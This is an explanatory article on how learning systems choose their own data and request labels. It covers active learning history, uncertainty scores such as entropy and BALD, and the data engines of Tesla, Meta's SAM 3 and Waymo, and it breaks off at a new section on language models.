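# Self-directed data collection: how learning systems find their own failures and request supervision

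## What it means for a model to direct its own data collection

In self-directed data collection, a machine learning model's own outputs or evaluations determine which data or labels it gets next. A small example is a spam filter that sends the messages it can't classify confidently to a person to label. Another is a language model that scores its own answers, gets low scores in geometry, and searches for geometry problems to train on. The oldest branch of the subject is active learning, in which the learning program chooses the examples that people will label. This is useful because raw data are usually much easier to get than correct labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio takes nearly seven hours.

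Suppose engineers want a program that identifies the type of road sign in a cropped photograph. Writing rules for every angle, shadow and national design would be impractical, so they use supervised learning. People called annotators give each of many photographs a label, which is the correct sign type. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Cameras on cars take far more photographs than annotators can label, and the photographs that the engineers have but nobody has labelled are called the unlabelled pool.

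Most of that pool is of little use. A model that has trained on 20,000 stop signs gains almost nothing from the next one. Its errors lie elsewhere, because some types of road sign are very common and many others are rare. For *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million images in 454 categories, an average of nearly 2,300 training images per category. Their test of rare signs covers the categories with fewer than 50 test images. Given the dataset's fixed split, each of those categories has fewer than about 220 training images, including artificially altered copies. Lu, Xiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* that conventional image networks do substantially worse on such rare categories.

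Rare cases can account for most of a model's errors. In an invented example, a car passes 10,000 signs, and its model correctly identifies 99.5% of the 9,600 that belong to common types and 60% of the 400 that belong to rare types. It makes 48 mistakes on the common signs and 160 on the rare ones, so 4% of the signs account for more than three-quarters of the errors. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues more generally that the main obstacle to an accurate model is too little data on rare and atypical instances, more than label noise. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problem in self-driving cars to the rarity of safety-critical events in an environment with many variables.

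Labelling more photographs at random is a slow way out. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the arithmetic for news stories. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the class at all. (The chance of drawing none is about 61%.)

### The loop

The alternative is to let the model's own behaviour steer the buying of labels. A system of this kind goes round five steps.

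1. Find likely failures. The current model runs over inputs it has not trained on, and a procedure picks out those where its output is probably wrong. With road signs this might yield 5,000 photographs, many of them showing temporary signs at roadworks. They go on to the next step with whatever evidence raised the suspicion.
2. Choose queries. A query is one request for supervision: here a label, elsewhere a preference between two responses or a demonstration of a task. If the budget covers 300 labels, the system ranks the 5,000 candidates by an acquisition score, a number that estimates how useful each label would be, and sends 300 photographs to the annotators.
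3. Obtain answers. The annotators name the signs. In other applications the answer may come from a laboratory experiment, a program that checks results, or another model. Out of this step come 300 pairs of photograph and label.
4. Retrain. The new pairs join the old training set, and training produces a new model.
5. Test. The engineers measure the new model on photographs that played no part in training. The scores for each type of sign go back to the start of the loop, where they show which failures remain.

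When a model chooses which examples to have labeled, nobody has the right answers yet. Lewis and Gale compare their method with the older practice of retraining on misclassified examples and point out that, without labels, the classifier itself has to predict which examples it gets wrong. It may therefore never select a confident error, meaning a wrong output to which it assigns high probability.

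The 300 photographs are also a poor basis for estimating accuracy on the road, because they over-represent hard cases by design. Lewis and Gale's algorithm ends with retraining, and they list estimating a classifier's quality from a nonrandom sample as an open problem. A simple but expensive solution is to spend part of the budget on a random audit sample, a set of cases selected by chance rather than by the model, which someone checks independently.

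### Who chooses and who labels

A person or a program can carry out any of the five steps, but it matters most who chooses the queries and who answers them.

In ordinary model development, people choose the data and label it. An engineer reads through the model's errors, notices that it misreads temporary speed limits, and orders more labelled photographs of them. Tesla automates part of this work with its data engine, a repeated cycle of deploying a model, finding its failures, labelling similar cases and retraining. In active learning, the model chooses the examples and people decide the correct labels. At the other extreme, the model also does the labelling, and trains on its own answers, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.

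Letting a model label its own data is a bigger change than letting it choose which data people label. A badly chosen query wastes an annotator's time and leaves a gap in the training data, but a person still supplies the label. When the model supplies a pseudo-label instead, any mistake in it is treated as truth during training. Many systems combine elements of both approaches. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require a self-improving model to run without ongoing human annotation or correction, but they allow it to use separate teacher models, automatic verifiers and critics (models that judge another model's outputs).

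Directing data collection differs from reweighting or filtering data that already have labels. Many training methods show a model its hardest examples more often or discard the easy ones. Because the correct answers are known, the program can find its errors by comparing each output with them. These methods add nothing to what the annotators have already supplied. Yang and colleagues treat scoring and filtering as a separate stage, data selection, which follows data acquisition. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for its own method, which generates new examples aimed at diagnosed weaknesses rather than only filtering or reweighting old ones.

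Experiments can blur the distinction. Lewis and Gale already had labels for all their texts and looked one up whenever the algorithm requested it. Their experiment still tested active learning, because the algorithm could not use a label before requesting it.

### Origins

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner that has to identify an unknown set by asking a teacher questions. In Angluin's poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents one pair of hands and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole rule, for instance that the first hand wins if it holds two or three cards of equal value, and asks whether the rule is right. If the rule is wrong, the teacher must provide a counterexample, which is a pair of hands for which the rule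 gives the wrong result.

Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner must ask. Angluin considers logical formulas of the type "A and B, or C and D", with no "not" in them. If the teacher answers each wrong rule with a counterexample, a learner with both kinds of query can identify such a formula with at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries, where n is the number of variables and m the number of terms joined by "or". For 40 variables and 21 terms, that is at most 862 queries. If the teacher answers a wrong rule with only "no", Angluin proves that some families of formulas of this size require any learner to ask at least 2²⁰ − 1 questions in the worst case, which is over a million.

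Angluin also thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly. She suggested instead drawing classified cases at random and looking for one that contradicts the rule. As in the road-sign problem, this finds common failures quickly but rare ones slowly.

Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989) applied queries to neural networks in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, which proposed selective sampling. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) developed the method in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. The later paper opens with the problem of finding the point on a line of length 1 where "no" turns into "yes". To locate that point within a distance ε, a learner with random examples needs a number of labels that grows as (1/ε) ln(1/ε). A learner that picks its own points can halve the remaining interval with each label,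 so the number grows only as ln(1/ε). Ten labels narrow the interval to about a thousandth of the line.

For harder problems, Cohn and colleagues define a region of uncertainty, which contains every input on which two candidate rules disagree even though both fit all the labels so far. A label from outside the region changes nothing, since every rule that fits the existing labels already predicts it. The learner can therefore draw inputs freely from the world and request a label only when an input falls inside the region. An unlabelled pool is valuable because the learner can draw inputs from it without requesting their labels.

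Computing the region exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the researchers tried approximating it by having a network query the points where its own output was uncertain. This failed badly on a task whose positive cases lay inside two separate triangles. In one run, the initial random sample missed one triangle, and ten rounds of querying never found it because the network confidently classified that area as negative. To fix this, they trained two networks, one that marks as few inputs positive as the labels allow and one that marks as many, and queried the points where the two disagreed. The gain was modest on a realistic problem, predicting whether an electrical power system was secure. With 2,500 examples, the error fell from 4.82% under random sampling to 4.21%.

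Lewis and Gale, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used a simpler rule with a single classifier. In each round, the classifier scores every unlabelled text, and a person labels the few it is least certain about. They called this uncertainty sampling and tested it on 319,463 news headlines, training classifiers to recognise ten rare categories, one at a time. Each run started from three examples of the category and added four labels per round. With 999 labels, the classifiers were usually about as good as classifiers trained on every headline, or better, and in some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to match them. Lewis and Gale cautioned that where the classifiers did better than those trained on the full dataset, it was probably because their training method handled large datasets badly. None of the methods they tried worked for one category, "tickertalk".

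### Where the candidates come from

Settles sorts active learning into three settings according to the source of the inputs. In one, which Angluin's theory describes, the learner constructs its own queries. A road-sign model might generate an image halfway between a stop sign and a no-entry sign, which a person could not sensibly label. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang had this problem with handwritten characters in 1992, when many of the images their network generated were hybrids containing no recognisable symbol. Angluin had foreseen a similar problem in medicine, where a program might struggle to produce a realistic simulated X-ray. Constructed queries work better when an experiment, rather than a person, provides the answer. Settles gives the example of the "robot scientist" of King and colleagues (2004), which designed and ran its own experiments on yeast mutants and cut the cost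 of materials a hundredfold compared with randomly generated experiments.

In a stream, real inputs arrive one at a time and the system immediately decides whether to ask about each or discard it. This suits a device with little memory, such as a camera in a car. With a pool, the system ranks the whole collection before asking, as Lewis and Gale's did. Settles found pools much more common in applied work. In his example of 400 artificial points in two clusters, 30 random labels gave 70% accuracy, and 30 chosen by uncertainty gave 90%. When the task was to tell real baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 labels gave 73% accuracy if chosen at random and 81% if chosen by uncertainty. Streams and pools avoid nonsense queries, but they limit the model to asking about inputs that happened to be recorded.

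### Language models

Yang and colleagues describe three ways a language model can acquire data. In static curation, the model sifts existing sources. They cite Craw4LLM, a web crawler that scores pages by their likely value for training. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages. In environment interaction, the model browses websites, runs code or uses other tools, and the record of these interactions becomes training data. In synthetic generation, it writes new examples from its own knowledge. This is a return to the constructed query, except that the text is now legible and the model often supplies the answer too.

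Acquisition is one of five components in their framework. Data selection, model optimisation (retraining) and inference refinement (improving answers without changing the model) follow it, and autonomous evaluation runs alongside all four. In the pipeline they envisage, the model continuously assesses its own weaknesses and, in each round, decides which pathway to use, collects the data and passes them to the later stages.

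That pipeline is a design for a complete system, but parts of it exist. ALAS, another system in the survey, draws up a curriculum for a subject, retrieves current material from the web, turns it into questions and answers, trains on them, and revises the curriculum based on the evaluation results. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives a language-model agent written instructions for a similar job. The agent reviews failures in earlier training and on benchmarks (standard tests), infers what data would address them, and chooses whether to start from local files, external datasets, synthetic examples or another model's outputs. It must also flag risks such as test material leaking into the training data. The benchmark largely determines what counts as a failure, and the agent will not look for data to address a weakness that neither the benchmark nor the earlier training reveals.

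## From hand-run dataset iteration to automated data engines

Improving a dataset by hand follows much the same loop, except that people carry out every step.

Someone notices a kind of input that the model keeps getting wrong and describes it, for instance as "stop signs partly hidden by leaves". The team searches its recordings for more inputs that fit the description, writes labeling rules for annotators, and retrains the model. The team also keeps some of the new examples out of training as a regression test, a fixed set of cases that every later model has to get right.

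The description matters because one misread photograph adds almost nothing to a training set of a million, while a description lets the team search for similar images. The labelling rules matter because annotators may disagree about unusual cases. For example, the stop sign on a school bus's folded arm is still a stop sign, but drivers don't have to obey it. If half the annotators mark it and half leave it out, the new labels contradict each other. The regression test matters because retraining changes the whole model, so a fix for hidden signs can bring back an old mistake with some other sign.

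### Tesla's hidden stop signs

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts a case that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described in a February 2020 talk. Stop signs are surprisingly varied. Construction workers wave them, school buses carry them, and some share a pole with other signs. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, had particular trouble with signs behind foliage. Engineers could tell partly because the boxes it drew around these signs flickered. A real sign does not vanish and reappear several times a second, so the flicker revealed an error before anyone had labelled anything.

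The engineers took images of partly hidden signs from their existing dataset and trained a separate model to detect them. They sent this detector to customers' cars, which used it to find similar images and sent back tens of thousands. The engineers then trained Autopilot's sign recognition on the new examples.

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes how such a search can run inside a car. Engineers collect a hundred or a thousand images with and without the thing they want, such as a tunnel exit. They run these through the cars' existing driving network and record the numbers in one of its inner layers, such as the second to last. They then train a small program, called a trigger classifier, to tell from those numbers whether an image shows a tunnel exit. The car already computes the numbers to drive, so the classifier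 needs little extra computing power, and Tesla can send it to cars wirelessly without changing the driving software.

In the car, the trigger scores the camera images. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the image with details such as speed and location. Engineers can add conditions, such as a limit of one image per car every 30 minutes. The images are then reviewed and annotated, and a new driving network is trained on them. The patent describes what such a system could do, which is weaker evidence than a description of what Tesla's cars did.

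Setting the trigger's threshold is hard when the target is rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a hidden stop sign, and a trigger catches 90% of these but also fires on 1% of all other images. A million images then yield 90 hidden signs and about 10,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold might catch only half of the signs but fire wrongly on just one image in 10,000, which gives 50 signs and 100 false alarms, few enough for reviewers to check. But the 50 signs it misses are probably those least like the engineers' first examples, and they may be the most useful for training the driving network.

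Unlike uncertainty sampling, a trigger selects data that resembles a category a person has named. It can therefore find confident errors, such as a hidden sign that the driving network rules out with high confidence. But it misses categories nobody has thought of, while a model's uncertainty can sometimes reveal problems no engineer expected.

### Tesla's engine in 2021

By June 2021, Tesla was running this procedure on a much larger scale. The company wanted to drop radar from its cars and have a neural network estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone. Karpathy explained the method at a workshop of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, customers' cars were by then running 221 manually implemented triggers.

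TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that the team took four months to develop the triggers. Some fired on disagreement, such as inconsistent results from two cameras or from a camera and the radar. Others fired on situations engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering or leaving a tunnel, or a car with objects on top.

The new network first ran in shadow mode, making predictions in customers' cars without sending commands to the steering or brakes. Tesla compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. If a driver braked when the new network detected a clear road, that suggested the network might be wrong. Engineers used the data the cars sent back to adjust the triggers, turn wrong predictions into tests, add similar examples to the dataset and retrain the network. They repeated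 this process seven times. The final dataset held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

Nobody could draw six billion boxes by hand, so large neural networks produced most of the labels and people corrected them. These networks were too slow to run in a car, but they could work on recordings. If a truck hides a motorcycle for two seconds, a program can use the rest of the clip to work out where the motorcycle was. Radar data provided a further check. Karpathy did not say how much human correction this took. Electrek (2021) wrote in December that Tesla had reportedly hired thousands of people to label data.

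Karpathy had already named the long-term aim Operation Vacation. Electrek reported from an earlier talk that the idea was to automate most of the work of training the networks, so that the team could almost sit back while the networks improved, as long as new data kept coming from the cars. The 2021 engine was still some way short of that. People devised and wrote the triggers and checked and edited the labels, and about 20 people worked full time on building the networks.

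When someone at the workshop asked whether triggers could be automated, Karpathy doubted that general triggers would correctly represent how the network fails. He called the difficulty of tunnels "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". Dynamically Typed suggested a candidate for the 222nd trigger, a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. Few people would think to list such a case beforehand, though it seems obvious once someone has met it.

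Some outside researchers doubted that more data would be enough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, the computer-vision researcher Marc Pollefeys argued that feeding ever more data to a learning system that mostly works would not make it almost never fail. He said that making ten times fewer mistakes is "a gigantic effort".

Arithmetic supports at least part of the objection. Suppose the most common category of error accounts for 10% of all errors and the hundredth most common accounts for 0.1%. Writing a trigger takes about as much thought for either category, but fixing the second removes only a hundredth as many errors. Easier searching and labelling reduce the work for each category, but someone still has to think of it.

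All this describes Tesla in 2021. The company has since moved towards a single network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

### Meta's engine for SAM 3

Tesla automated the search and much of the labelling, but people still checked the labels. Meta also automated part of the checking. Its model SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and draws an outline, called a mask, around every matching object in an image or video. Annotators must mask every school bus in a training picture, because training on an unmasked bus teaches the model to ignore buses. The model also needs many pictures in which the phrase matches nothing. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase is absent from the picture in 88.5% of the pairs in its main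 image dataset.

The engine breaks the labelling into small jobs. One model suggests phrases for an image, and another draws candidate masks. Mask verification then accepts or rejects each mask. Exhaustivity verification checks whether the accepted masks cover every instance of the phrase. If they don't, the image-phrase pair goes to a person, who adds, removes or redraws masks.

The researchers built the engine in four phases. In the first, existing programs proposed phrases and masks for a random sample of images from a web collection, and people did all the checking. This produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, which the researchers used to train the first version of SAM 3.

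In the second phase, the researchers used the annotators' decisions to train AI verifiers, versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 that can read images and carry out both checks. Pairs that the verifiers passed needed no human attention. The researchers retrained SAM 3 six times during this phase, and the dataset grew by 122 million pairs, 28 times the number that people had checked in the first phase.

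The third phase expanded the material to 15 datasets. To find rare concepts, the researchers used a catalogue of 22.4 million entries they had built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also sought out crowded scenes and very small objects. The phase added 19.5 million pairs and included seven more rounds of training for SAM 3 and three for the verifiers.

In the fourth phase they moved on to video, which takes far longer to annotate. Automatic filters searched around a million hours of video for short clips with crowds of similar objects or other tracking problems. People verified everything in the resulting set of 52,500 videos with 467,000 tracked objects.

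One part of the engine finds SAM 3's confident errors without asking a person. Suppose a picture has a verified mask for "gray Siamese cat". A program proposes related phrases that should not apply, such as "tabby cat", and gives them to the current SAM 3. If SAM 3 outlines the Siamese cat in response, it has made a mistake, and the picture goes into the training set with "tabby cat" marked as absent. This works because the existing label identifies the animal. In a comparison of smaller training runs, increasing the number of these misleading phrases from none to 30 per image raised the main benchmark score from 28.3 to 43.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

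#### How good the AI verifiers were

To compare the verifiers with people, the researchers used cases that several annotators had judged. They held out one annotator's answer and treated the majority answer among the rest as correct. On mask verification, the AI agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, and the held-out annotator did so 75% of the time. On exhaustivity, the figures were 81.1% for the AI and 81.8% for the annotator. The verifiers could therefore predict annotators' decisions about as well as another annotator could. However, a misunderstanding shared by most annotators would count as correct in this test.

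The researchers also timed annotation of food and drink, a subject on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers for this test. Annotators starting with only the phrase averaged 90 seconds per pair. Giving them candidate masks from SAM 3 reduced the time only to 86 seconds. Splitting the job into two checks and a correction, all still done by people, reduced it to 50 seconds, and having the AI verifiers do the two checks reduced it to 23.

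The researchers report that the last step doubled throughput. By these figures, though, reorganising the human work saved more time (36 seconds) than the AI verifiers did (27). The doubling also depends on how many phrases are absent from their pictures. With AI verifiers, an absent phrase took 6 seconds of human time instead of 30, while a phrase that was present still took 152 instead of 207. With the same timings but only half of the phrases absent, throughput would have risen to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

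For video, by contrast, people who started from SAM 3's proposals needed 40% more time per phrase than people who started from scratch, though they also found 9% more objects. The timings measure only labeling speed, so they do not show that training on the failures the engine sent to people improved SAM 3 more than training on an equal number of random images would have.

Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) says the arrangement is meant to direct annotators to the cases where the current model fails. This works only if the verifiers recognise failures. In new domains, Carion and colleagues found that the mask verifier was typically as good as people straight away, but the exhaustivity verifier was typically worse until it had trained on a few thousand labelled examples from the new domain. This makes sense, since judging a mask means looking at one marked object, while judging completeness means recognising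 unfamiliar objects that nobody has marked.

The food test went further and left people out of the labelling. The researchers trained SAM 3 on three versions of the new data: its own raw pseudo-labels, pseudo-labels filtered by the AI verifiers, and human-corrected labels. The raw pseudo-labels helped a little, and the filtered ones helped much more. With enough filtered labels, the model caught up with the one trained on human-corrected labels, but only when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of the earlier, high-quality data from other subjects. Without that data, it stayed further behind, mainly because no person had added the masks that SAM 3 missed. The automatic labelling of food therefore depended on a great deal of earlier human work on other subjects, and the researchers needed a human-labelled food benchmark to find out that it had succeeded.

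Smaller models trained only on outside datasets scored 23.7 on the main benchmark. Adding data that only AI had checked raised the score to 32.8. Adding the engine's main dataset instead, which included human corrections, raised it to 45.5, even though the AI-checked dataset had several times as many pairs. The main dataset may have helped more partly because it resembles the benchmark.

### Waymo's critic

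In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, describes a loop in which people don't have to write the corrections either. The loop uses three systems, which are the Driver, which plans the car's movements, the Simulator, which generates roads and traffic for the Driver to practise in, and the Critic, which judges the driving.

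The Driver does much of its training in simulation, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions, but the loop that collects new data begins on real roads. The Critic reviews records of driverless trips and flags poor driving, such as a needlessly hard stop. Waymo then generates a better way of handling the same situation and trains the Driver on it. The new version drives in the Simulator while the Critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo releases it only after a separate safety process confirms that it poses no unreasonable risk.

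A second post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), describes some of the human role. Riders and local communities also report problems. Automatic labellers categorise the data, the Critic covers millions of road miles a week, and engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. Release decisions combine measurements with expert human judgment.

Waymo argues that only cars driving with nobody at the wheel reveal certain failures, because a human driver corrects for them without noticing. Waymo has an interest in making this argument, but shadow mode does have this limit, because the network's decisions don't control the car. If the network would have drifted slightly left, the car stays where the driver put it, and Tesla never sees what the drift would have led to a few seconds later.

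The 2026 post also warns that without a discerning critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But according to the 2025 post, engineers adapt the Driver, Simulator and Critic from the same large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has never learned to tell a child in a costume from a traffic cone, the Driver may go too close and the Critic may not flag the error. The Simulator may also produce costumed children that behave like cones. Training on machine-made labels generally carries this risk that a model and its judge share the same errors.

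Although the Critic shares a base with the Driver, it can learn to detect different things because it has a different task and examines a trip afterwards, when the outcome is known. The full-sized critic model is also too big to run on a car. Waymo has checks outside the learning loop as well, including riders' complaints and separate software in the car that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Whether this is enough depends on how often the Critic and the Driver miss the same thing, and neither post gives a figure for that.

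The posts claim a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That result reflects the whole system, including its maps, laser and radar sensors, and cautious limits on where it operates, so it doesn't measure how much the Critic contributed.

Most of what is known about all three engines comes from the companies that built them. Meta's account is the easiest to check, because the company released the model and the benchmark, and the machine-learning conference ICLR included *SAM 3* in its 2026 programme. Tesla's account comes from talks that were also meant to recruit staff, and Waymo's comes from its own blog. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends to the industry would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing and road data.

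### Who does what

| Step | Tesla, 2021 | Meta's SAM 3, 2025 | Waymo, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a failure | Engineers, by writing triggers | Researchers, by writing the rules for the two checks | Waymo's staff, by tuning the Critic |
| Find failures | Triggers in customers' cars | People at first, then mostly AI verifiers; people again for video | The Critic, riders and communities |
| Supply the right answer | Large networks and radar, with human editing | SAM 3 where its masks pass; people where they fail | Generated driving behaviour and automatic labellers |
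| Test the new model | Tests made from past errors, then shadow mode | A benchmark with human labels | The Simulator and the Critic |
| Decide on release | Tesla | Meta | A safety process with human experts |

The first row has changed least. Karpathy's engineers had to think of tunnels, and Meta's engine appears to pick new concepts by itself, but from a catalogue whose main branches the researchers chose by hand. A program can work through such a list far faster than a person, but adding a different kind of item to the list is harder. Karpathy's doubts date from 2021, and a current language model could probably suggest tunnels as a problem for cameras. People may therefore not have to come up with the categories for much longer, though someone would still have to decide which suggestions matter.

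People also set the labelling policy, such as whether the mask for "mirror" includes the frame. Either choice works if the labels are consistent. Carion and colleagues observed that when about half of the training labels follow one reading of a phrase and half follow another, the model learns to give both answers with 50% confidence each. Collecting more labels with the same mix only reinforces this split. The researchers wrote guidelines to reduce the ambiguity, had three experts label the main test images, and gave SAM 3 an extra component that chooses between two readings. That component reduced overlapping masks by 15%. A loop that selects uncertain cases would keep sending images of mirrors to annotators until someone decided whether to include the frame.

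Failure is harder to define than the edge of a mirror, because it involves conflicting aims. Waymo's Critic looks for breaches of safety and traffic law, as well as uncomfortable braking and jerky turns. A car that brakes for every pedestrian near the kerb is cautious but gives its passengers a rough ride. People have to decide how much discomfort is acceptable before the Critic can learn it. An engineer who improves a dataset by hand can look at a batch of flagged cases and conclude that the standard was wrong, but an automated loop keeps training the Driver towards the standard it was given, and its scores keep rising even if that standard is bad. Complaints from riders and neighbours are therefore valuable, because these people can object to driving that the Critic rates highly.

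## Finding likely errors from the model's own uncertainty

The data engines at Tesla, Meta and Waymo found failures with separate tools: triggers, verifiers and a critic. The model's own output is a clue that takes less work to obtain. A classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and these probabilities are available before anyone has labelled the input. If they are spread over several labels, the most probable label is more likely to be wrong.

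### Three uncertainty scores

Uncertainty sampling needs a rule that turns a list of probabilities into one number. There are three common ones:

- Least confidence is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label.
- Margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, so a small margin means high uncertainty.
- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the labels and measured in bits. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely labels 2 bits.

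The scores can rank the same photographs differently. Suppose a model gives photograph A a 50% chance of showing a 30 speed limit sign, 45% an 80 sign and 5% a 50 sign. It gives photograph B a 60% chance of showing a roadworks sign and 10% for each of four other warning signs.

| Score | Photograph A | Photograph B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.50 | A |
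| Entropy | 1.23 bits | 1.77 bits | B |

Entropy ranks B higher because it counts the probability spread over all the unlikely labels, which has little effect on the margin. If the aim is to classify more signs correctly, A is probably the better query, since a small change to the model could change its predicted label. With only two possible labels, the three scores always produce the same ranking. Comparisons on real tasks have given mixed results, though all three usually beat random selection.

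### Separating noise from ignorance

None of these scores shows why a model is uncertain. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that a speed limit sign could equally well read 30 or 80. A good model gives each 50%, and more training won't change that. The annotator can only guess too, so the label is wasted. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, aleatoric. Another photograph is sharp but shows a foreign design missing from the training set, and the model again splits its probability 50/50. Here a few labels could teach the model to recognize every later sign of that design. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it.

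One model's prediction looks the same in both cases, but comparing predictions from several models can distinguish them. Query by committee, introduced in 1992, trains several models on the same labels and selects the inputs on which they disagree most. Cohn and colleagues' pair of networks, one strict and one generous, was a committee of two.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a precise measure of disagreement. They started from the idea that the best query is the one whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters, its internal numbers. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer. For 5,000 photographs and 454 types of sign, that is 2.27 million updates. But the information a label gives about the parameters equals the information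 the parameters give about the label. The same quantity can therefore be calculated from the predictions alone:

BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Here H is entropy, x is the candidate input, and BALD stands for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

In a committee of two, suppose both members assign 50/50 to the blurred photograph. Their average prediction and their individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the BALD score is 0. For the foreign sign, one member assigns 99/1 and the other 1/99. The average is again 50/50, with 1 bit of entropy, but each member's own prediction has only about 0.08 bits, so the score is about 0.92 bits. BALD therefore selects the foreign sign, although plain entropy ranks the two photographs equally.

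Counting votes is cruder than BALD because it ignores how confident each member is. Two members that predict 51/49 and 49/51 split their votes as evenly as two that predict 99/1 and 1/99, but the first pair's BALD score is close to zero. Houlsby and colleagues also cite earlier demonstrations in which methods based on entropy alone kept querying the noisiest inputs.

Model committees used in practice are often simpler. In *An Active Learning Pipeline for NLU Error Detection in Conversational Agents*, Pascual, Bercher and colleagues (2023) wanted to improve a small, fast classifier that identifies what a user is asking an assistant to do. They trained two larger language models on the same labels, ran them offline, and selected every message on which the three models disagreed. Starting with 10% of the training data, they repeatedly added these messages with their correct labels. The small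 classifier matched its full-data score with 36% of the labels on real data from the car industry, and with 26% and 55% on two public datasets. They did not report results for random samples of the same size, so some of the saving may have come from repetition in the datasets.

### What ensembles can estimate

The BALD average covers every possible setting of the parameters, weighted by how probable the data make it, so it can't be computed in practice for a large neural network. The usual substitute is an average over a deep ensemble, which is the same network trained several times from different random starting values. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced ensembles as a way to estimate a network's uncertainty. Splitting an ensemble's total uncertainty into noise and epistemic uncertainty is standard for active learning, according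 to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

An ensemble only roughly approximates the score. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that the score is defined only if the parameters are random, and five training runs are a very small sample of their possible values. The ensemble members also share their data and design, so they may make the same mistakes.

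The BALD score is also disputed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found several inconsistencies in it and questioned whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to a total. One complaint is that complete ignorance doesn't get the highest score. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for a yes-or-no label, the score is only 0.28 bits, far below the 0.92 bits for two highly confident members that contradict each other. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) raises a more practical complaint, citing evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data are substantially noisy, the setting where BALD is supposed to improve on entropy.

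### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the signs it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Choosing queries from a pool mostly depends on a separate ability, which is ranking examples by how likely the model is to be wrong. A model that assigns 99% confidence where it should assign 90%, and 90% where it should assign 60%, is badly overconfident. But it still selects the same 300 photographs for annotation as a calibrated model would, because their order hasn't changed.

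Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed threshold. For example, when inputs arrive in a stream, Settles describes one approach that queries every input whose score exceeds a set minimum. With an overconfident model, the system would query too rarely.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra ranked problems fairly well by how likely it was to solve them, but was very poorly calibrated. They had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

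The study uses three common measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the forecasts into bands and averages the gap between forecast and success rate. It was 0.513, where 0 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. AUROC, which measures only ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

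That ranking would have been useful, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70. These rates are imprecise, since they rest on only nine successes. The model also left out every problem it rated below 50%, so the study can't show how well it recognises problems it is likely to fail.

### Uncertainty in language models

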